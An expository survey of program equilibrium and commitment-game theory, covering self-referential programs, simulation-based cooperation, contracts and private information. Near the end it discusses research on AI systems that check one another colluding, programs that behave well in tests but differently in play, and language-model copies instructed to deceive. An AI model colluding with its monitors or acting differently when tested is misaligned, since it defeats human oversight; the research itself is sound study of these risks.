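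Fortnow's argument about chess is more speculative. Let a win be worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. In the earlier models, equilibrium requires perfect play, which no person or machine achieves by searching every line of the game. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a program that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps earns its owner less than 1 even if it wins, so resigning at once would be better. If no fast method of perfect play exists, then perfect play is not an equilibrium. Fortnow suggests that players would instead search a few moves ahead, estimate the value of each position, and stop when further search would lose more to discounting than it would gain through better play. He offers no proof and thinks the exact equilibrium would be extremely difficult to work out.

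### Programs that do the same thing in different words

Fortnow's programs can simulate unfamiliar programs, but they still recognize partners by their text. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave an example of how easily this can fail. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules are equivalent, but the programs defect against each other because their text differs.

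The mistake does more harm in Fortnow's model. Suppose the players agree on a lottery, but each formats the program differently and expects the other to have used their format. Because the texts don't match, each program simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn. Neither halts, so both players get zero, which is worse than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Comparing behavior instead of text does not work in general, because no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, as Levine and Szentes (2006) show in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* The standard argument starts with any program P and a second program that runs P and then cooperates. The second program is equivalent to one that simply cooperates if and only if P halts. A procedure that could always test equivalence could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved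 impossible.

A program can avoid the general problem by checking something narrower, such as whether the opponent will cooperate. One approach is to search for a mathematical proof that it will, cooperate if the search succeeds, and defect if it fails. Two copies of such a program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "this program cooperates with its copy". The program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of P, so the theorem's condition holds, a proof exists, and the copies cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have checked a version with limited proof length in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.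 This approach is difficult to use against a program that is hard to analyze, such as a large neural network.

### Running the other program

Simulation requires less understanding of the opponent's program. The simplest version runs the opponent's program and copies its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

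If both players submit this program, each simulation in the chain has a chance ε of ending it, so the chain eventually stops, after about ten runs on average when ε = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that action, so both players always cooperate. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

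With J. V. Howard's payoffs, a player who switches to defection gains 1, but the opponent's program then defects with probability 1 − ε, which lowers the player's payoff by 2. Defection therefore brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/2. The spacing and wording of the code don't matter. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld proves that this program also cooperates with three kinds of proof-searching program, given suitable settings, whereas the copy-checking program cooperates with none of them. "Robust" remains an informal term here, and Oesterheld told Filan that the literature has no formal solution concept for it.

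This robustness would be a weakness if computing time reduced players' payoffs. A player could replace Oesterheld's program with one that always cooperates, get the same response and avoid the time spent on simulation. The opponent would then do better by defecting. Fortnow's program prevents this by checking the other program's text and punishing any change, including harmless shortcuts.

### The limits of simulation

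A program that runs its opponent only once can miss occasional cheating. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 has $3 to keep or send. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 1 sends the money three times in four, and player 2 averages $2.25 instead of the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, player 2's average drops to about $1.69, so cheating is no longer profitable.

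With three players, Oesterheld's program may not halt. If each copy simulates both opponents, one simulation leads to two, then four, and so on. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for ε = 0.1 the process ends only one time in nine. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent keeps the process finite and works in some games, but not in the earlier game where player 1 can transfer money between players 2 and 3. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, that doesn't show whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

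Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prevent programs from simulating one another forever by giving each program a list of random numbers. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the front of the list, which puts them at earlier positions. The chain of simulations can't be longer than the original count. The total number of simulations can still grow very large, but storing and reusing the results keeps the average running time finite.

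If all the programs receive the same list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. It covers every feasible payoff that gives each player strictly more than their minmax payoff, including payoffs that need a shared lottery.

Without a shared list, the theorem fails. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four and makes its simulated actions agree within each run. The other programs each detect defection three times in four, but independently, so they both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get if everyone cooperated. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues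 prove that programs cannot sustain full cooperation in this game if they learn about each other only through simulation and may not punish by running forever.

Cooperation is easier when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, because it then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. In the transfer game, which has this form, a defector gains 5, but each of the other two players takes away 3 with probability at least 1 − ε, so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

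The players might create a shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player write a random seed into their program and that the programs combine the seeds by exclusive-or, much as in Fortnow's proof. But a seed of fixed length can produce only a finite number of lists, which limits how high the count can go. A program at the highest possible position can't be running inside another program's simulation, so it could defect undetected. The possible gain shrinks as the seeds get longer, but Cooper and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

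## Contracts that refer to other contracts, private information and imperfect observation

In a 2012 *Econometrica* paper, Peters and Szentes replace programs with contracts that do not have to be run. Each contract is a finite text in a formal language of arithmetic. Every text has its own whole number, called its Gödel code, and a contract specifies which actions its owner may take, given the codes of the submitted contracts. All players submit contracts at the same time, work out which actions the contracts permit, and then choose among those actions.

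### A law that refers to itself

Suppose state A wants to exempt state B's residents from tax, but only if B has a reciprocal law. It isn't enough for B to exempt A's residents unconditionally, because A would then have no reason to exempt B's. So a reciprocal law must exempt the residents of any state that has a reciprocal law, which makes the definition circular.

A law can't simply quote its own code, because writing the number into the text generally changes the code. Peters and Szentes start instead from a template with a blank, which in plain English would read:

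> Exempt the other state's residents if its law has the same code as the text you get by taking text number ___ and writing that number in its blank. Otherwise, tax them.

Suppose this template has the code 500 and we write 500 in its blank. The finished law then refers to the text produced by filling the blank in text number 500 with 500. Since text number 500 is the template, that text is the finished law itself. If both states adopt it, each finds that the other's law has the right code, and both grant the exemption. If only one state adopts it, that state finds a different code and taxes the other's residents. J. V. Howard's BASIC program used much the same trick, carrying a second copy of its instructions as data.

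The method also works when the players have different roles. If A should exempt B's residents fully and B should exempt A's only partly, each law has to refer to the other. With more players, each template has a blank for every player's template. The finished contracts prescribe the agreed actions unless exactly one player has submitted the wrong contract, in which case the others punish that player.

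### What the contracts can achieve

When everyone knows everyone's payoffs and nobody randomizes, Peters and Szentes prove that a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if it gives each player i at least

min over the others' actions a_−i of [ max over i's own actions a_i of u_i(a_i, a_−i) ].

This is the minmax payoff when the punishers can't randomize. No equilibrium can give a player less, because a player can submit a contract that permits every action, see what the others have committed to, and choose the best reply. The proof therefore covers the half of the folk theorem that Tennenholtz asserted without proof.

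In the prisoner's dilemma the formula gives 1, so contracts can support cooperation. In the game with fighting options it gives 3, because a copier who commits to one style lets the trend setter pick the other. The figure for that game was 1 in Fortnow's model and 2 with voluntary devices. The figures differ because Fortnow's punisher sees the deviator's action before replying, while here the deviator sees the punisher's action, and with voluntary devices neither sees the other's.

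No single outcome of that game gives both players 3, so it has no equilibrium without randomization. If players may randomize among the actions their contracts permit, the punishment payoff falls to 2. If they may also randomize over contracts, they can reach an even split of 5 each by using a jointly controlled lottery, which Peters and Szentes borrow from Kalai and colleagues.

### The case against chosen menus and halting programs

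Mutual exemption is also an equilibrium in a much simpler model, where each state chooses either a law with a fixed tax rule or a special law, r, and two states with law r exempt each other's residents by definition. Peters and Szentes object that the modeler has picked the set of contracts to get the desired outcome. A law that exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts, and so on forever, is arguably reciprocal too, but the model leaves it out. Each new game would also need new special laws, whereas the language Peters and Szentes use to write contracts stays the same for every game.

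The menu of divorce lawyers looks open to the same complaint, although Peters and Szentes expressly direct it only at the model with law r. A good answer is that Kalai and colleagues wanted to "map out the mathematical possibilities" of commitment devices, and one suitable set is enough to show that something is possible. The device space in their main theorem also supports every individually rational agreement in a game, so they didn't tailor it to one outcome. Showing that something is impossible is harder, because a richer menu might allow it. With known payoffs, Kalai and colleagues could rule out low payoffs by making devices voluntary. Peters and Szentes argue that no such simple fix exists once players have private information, which is their main reason for specifying the whole set of contracts.

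Peters and Szentes also consider it arbitrary to allow only programs that always halt. This criticism applies to Tennenholtz but not to Fortnow, who admits programs that run forever and specifies what happens to their owners. Peters and Szentes instead allow every function that an arithmetical formula can define, including some that no computer can calculate. A formula is true or false even if nobody can find out which, so the contracts always determine what each player may do. Their equilibrium contracts only compare codes, which is easy. But a deviator could submit a contract whose consequences nobody can work out, which fits badly with their wish for players to be able to deduce what their contracts require.

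They claim as a further advantage that a contract can respond to what another contract does, regardless of how it is worded. In their 2009 version, they mistakenly describe one example, a contract that cooperates with any contract equivalent to a given contract c, as obviously definable. For any sentence s of arithmetic, the contract "do what c does if s is true, and otherwise do the opposite" is equivalent to c exactly when s is true. A formula defining the set of contracts equivalent to c would therefore give us a formula defining the set of true sentences of arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can define that set.

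The model depends on this kind of limit. If formulas could always determine what other contracts do, players could write Wärneryd's contradictory strategy, which responds to each strategy by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. A contract can still require a proof that the other contract is equivalent to c, since arithmetic can express whether a proof exists. But the equilibrium contracts in the theorem compare codes, so they are as sensitive to wording as Tennenholtz's program.

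### Choosing a device as a way of sending a message

When players know different things, their choice of device can pass on information. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a treasure that is equally likely to be buried in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there. Player 2 lives at the second and knows whether it is there. Nobody lives at the third. The players can't talk. Each goes to one place, and they get the treasure only if they meet where it is buried.

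Without devices, the players can succeed two times in three. Each stays home if the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other's home, so they fail only when it is at the third place. They can't do better, because a player who doesn't have the treasure at home has to guess between two equally likely places.

Now suppose each player has two devices. The stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if that player chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if that player chose the flexible one. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They now always find the treasure.

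Their interests coincide here, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. The general case needs two more conditions. Economists call a player's private information the player's type. An agreement is incentive compatible if no type gains by posing as another. It is interim individually rational if, for each player, the others have a joint punishment that would leave no type of that player better off than under the agreement, given that the player doesn't know the others' types. Forges proved in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) that when players choose their commitments after learning their own types, they can achieve exactly the feasible payoffs that meet both conditions. As in the model with known payoffs, a single set of deterministic devices is enough to achieve all these payoffs.

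### Why contracts can do worse than a central designer

Peters and Szentes reach a less favorable result. In this game, Row has one of two equally likely types, and only Row knows which:

| | Column: b1 | Column: b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1, Row: a1** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Type 1, Row: a2** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **Type 2, Row: a1** | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Type 2, Row: a2** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A central designer could ask Row for the type and then tell both players what to do, so that each gets 3. Row has no reason to lie, since lying would earn only 2. Column has no reason to refuse, because without an agreement both players randomize evenly and Column averages 2.5.

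Contracts can't achieve this. Column has to act differently against the two types, so Row's contract must reveal the type. Column can therefore submit a contract that permits both actions, read Row's contract, and then decide. Suppose Row is type 1 and punishes Column by playing a1 with probability π. Column gets 4 − π from b1 and 5π − 1 from b2. Row's harshest punishment is π = 5/6, which gives Column 3 1/6 from either action. The same calculation holds for type 2, so Column always gets more than 3 by deviating.

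If Column could not learn Row's type, Row could punish by playing a2 as type 1 and a1 as type 2. Column would then average 1.5 with either action, so the agreement that gives each player 3 satisfies Forges's conditions. The two theorems differ on this game because a deviator in Peters and Szentes's model learns the other player's type before acting.

Peters and Szentes prove that players can't punish a deviation more severely by writing contracts that respond to its exact wording. For each player there is a fixed set of punishments, which may depend on the others' types, and the player can commit to anything and still face only those punishments. In the proof, the deviator uses self-reference to write a contract that takes account of how the others will respond to it.

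Contracts can achieve the same outcomes as a central designer if types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type. What a deviator learns about the others then doesn't change how much the punishment hurts. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* examines games of this kind in which a suitable punishment works against every type, such as games where players contribute to a public good. In these games, commitment can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game, but repetition can't always achieve what commitment can. Without private information, the two give the same payoffs.

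### Revealing information only to those who reciprocate

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) let devices reveal a player's type to some opponents and hide it from others. Players can't fake what they reveal. In equilibrium, each device shares its owner's type only with players who have chosen the expected devices, so a deviator learns nothing about the other players' types and faces Forges's harsher punishment. Because the devices verify types, the agreement need not be incentive compatible, and every feasible and interim individually rational payoff can be reached in equilibrium.

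They give the example of two countries close to war over territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, and has a weak point in one of two locations. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength and so prevent a needless war, but they would also find the weak point, which country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer to fight rather than let inspectors in. A conditional device lets it admit them only if country 1 has committed not to exploit what they find. This result depends on technology that lets players verify private facts, bind themselves on how to use them, and observe a shared random signal.

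### Agreements without enforceable punishments

All of these folk theorems assume that players can bind themselves to punish a deviator, even when doing so lowers their own payoffs. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, drop this assumption. In their model, the contracts bind everyone if they agree, but if any contract differs, all of them are void and the players choose freely in the original game. For example, a firm can't commit itself to giving its product away if a rival refuses to join a cartel.

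This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the original game already leads to mutual defection, the worst available punishment. It matters more in games where players could threaten something worse than ordinary play. An agreement now has to give each player at least what they would expect if negotiations failed, which depends on what the players have learned about one another from their offers. Celik and Peters compare a failed negotiation to a couple discussing marriage and failing to agree. The couple can still do whatever they did before, but each now knows more about the other.

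Their main example is a cartel negotiation between two firms in a market where the price is 80 minus total output. Firm 1's cost per unit is 48 or 56, and firm 2's is 52 or 80. Each cost is equally likely, and each firm knows only its own. If firm 1 refuses to join, firm 2 assumes that firm 1's cost is 56. When firm 2's offer reveals nothing about firm 2's cost, firm 1 can expect a profit of about 188.08 from refusing if its own cost is 48, and about 94.37 if it is 56.

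Now suppose firm 2 always includes a message in its offer if its cost is 52, and does so a quarter of the time if its cost is 80. After the message, firm 1 believes firm 2 has the low cost with probability 0.8; without it, firm 1 knows the cost is high. Firm 1's expected profits from refusing fall to 186 and 94. The extra information leaves firm 1 worse off because firm 2 knows what firm 1 has learned and adjusts its output.

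The drop is at most about 1 percent, but it allows cartel agreements that firm 1 would otherwise reject. Celik and Peters conclude that players who write their own contracts can achieve more than a central designer who also cannot punish anyone for refusing. Information in contracts can therefore prevent agreements, as in Peters and Szentes's example, or support them, depending on whether it helps or hurts the player who refuses. Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, studies a case in which players first talk without a mediator and can still reject a contract after hearing what the others know.

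### How much players need to see

In the models so far, players or their devices recognize a deviation with certainty. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2012) replace this certainty with an unreliable signal. Each player adopts a code of conduct, then receives an all-clear or an alarm about whether the opponent adopted the same one. A false alarm occurs with probability p when the codes match, and a correct one with probability q when they differ. The two players' signals are independent.

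Their prisoner's dilemma pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 when only one player defects. The code is to cooperate after an all-clear and defect after an alarm. Two players who follow it average 5 − 4p. A player who always defects gets 6 if the opponent receives an all-clear and 1 otherwise, for an average of 6 − 5q. Following the code is therefore at least as good if

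q ≥ 1/5 + (4/5)p.

A 20% chance of detection is enough if there are no false alarms, but it must be at least 28% if false alarms occur 10% of the time.

Repetition lowers this threshold. Suppose there are two rounds and no false alarms. After an all-clear, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's first move; after an alarm, the player defects twice. The most tempting deviation is to cooperate first and defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. It brings 5 + 6 = 11 if undetected, but only 0 + 1 = 1 if detected, because the opponent has defected from the start. The average is 11 − 10q, compared with 10 for following the code, so q needs to be only 1/10. Over T rounds, with T at least 2, a similar code requires

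q ≥ 1/(4T + 2).

For ten rounds that is 1/42, or about 2.4%. In a longer game, a player who plans to cheat at the end has more to lose if found out at the beginning.

These figures assume that every deviation has the same chance q of setting off the alarm. Block and Levine suggest that a program could produce an imperfect signal by comparing randomly chosen lines of the opponent's text with its own. But a deviator could then change a single line of a long program and rarely be caught. If a deviation doesn't raise the chance of an alarm, q equals p, and the condition for the one-round game fails for every p below 1.

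Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their November 2026 model, where each program receives a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent may have submitted. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent's program learns about them, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomization are those of the original game. Testing a program on sample cases, for example, won't support cooperation if the program can behave well in the tests and differently in the actual game.

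They also ran experiments with eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. A program cooperates only if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate, and the required probability is its "caution". With information about behavior and a caution of 0.8, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 one appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached full cooperation. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about the programs' text. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under full transparency.

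Block and Levine's thresholds are chances of detecting a deviation, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The sharp jump also depends on an assumption about two pairs of programs whose outcomes depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Cooperation between such systems would be collusion, so Duclaux and colleagues treat the thresholds as limits on how much information the systems can safely have about each other.

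People wrote the programs in all of these models, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a language model, Kimi-K2, write them. In each of ten stages, two copies of Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. The copies could revise their programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterward, as Kimi-K2 settled on variants of tit for tat. Over ten rounds, a program can respond to the opponent's earlier moves and has less need to read its code, so the experiment provides little evidence about the one-shot game that Tennenholtz studied.

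Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also instructed some copies to cooperate, some to deceive and some to maximize their payoffs. They then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the payoff maximizers displaced both other types.
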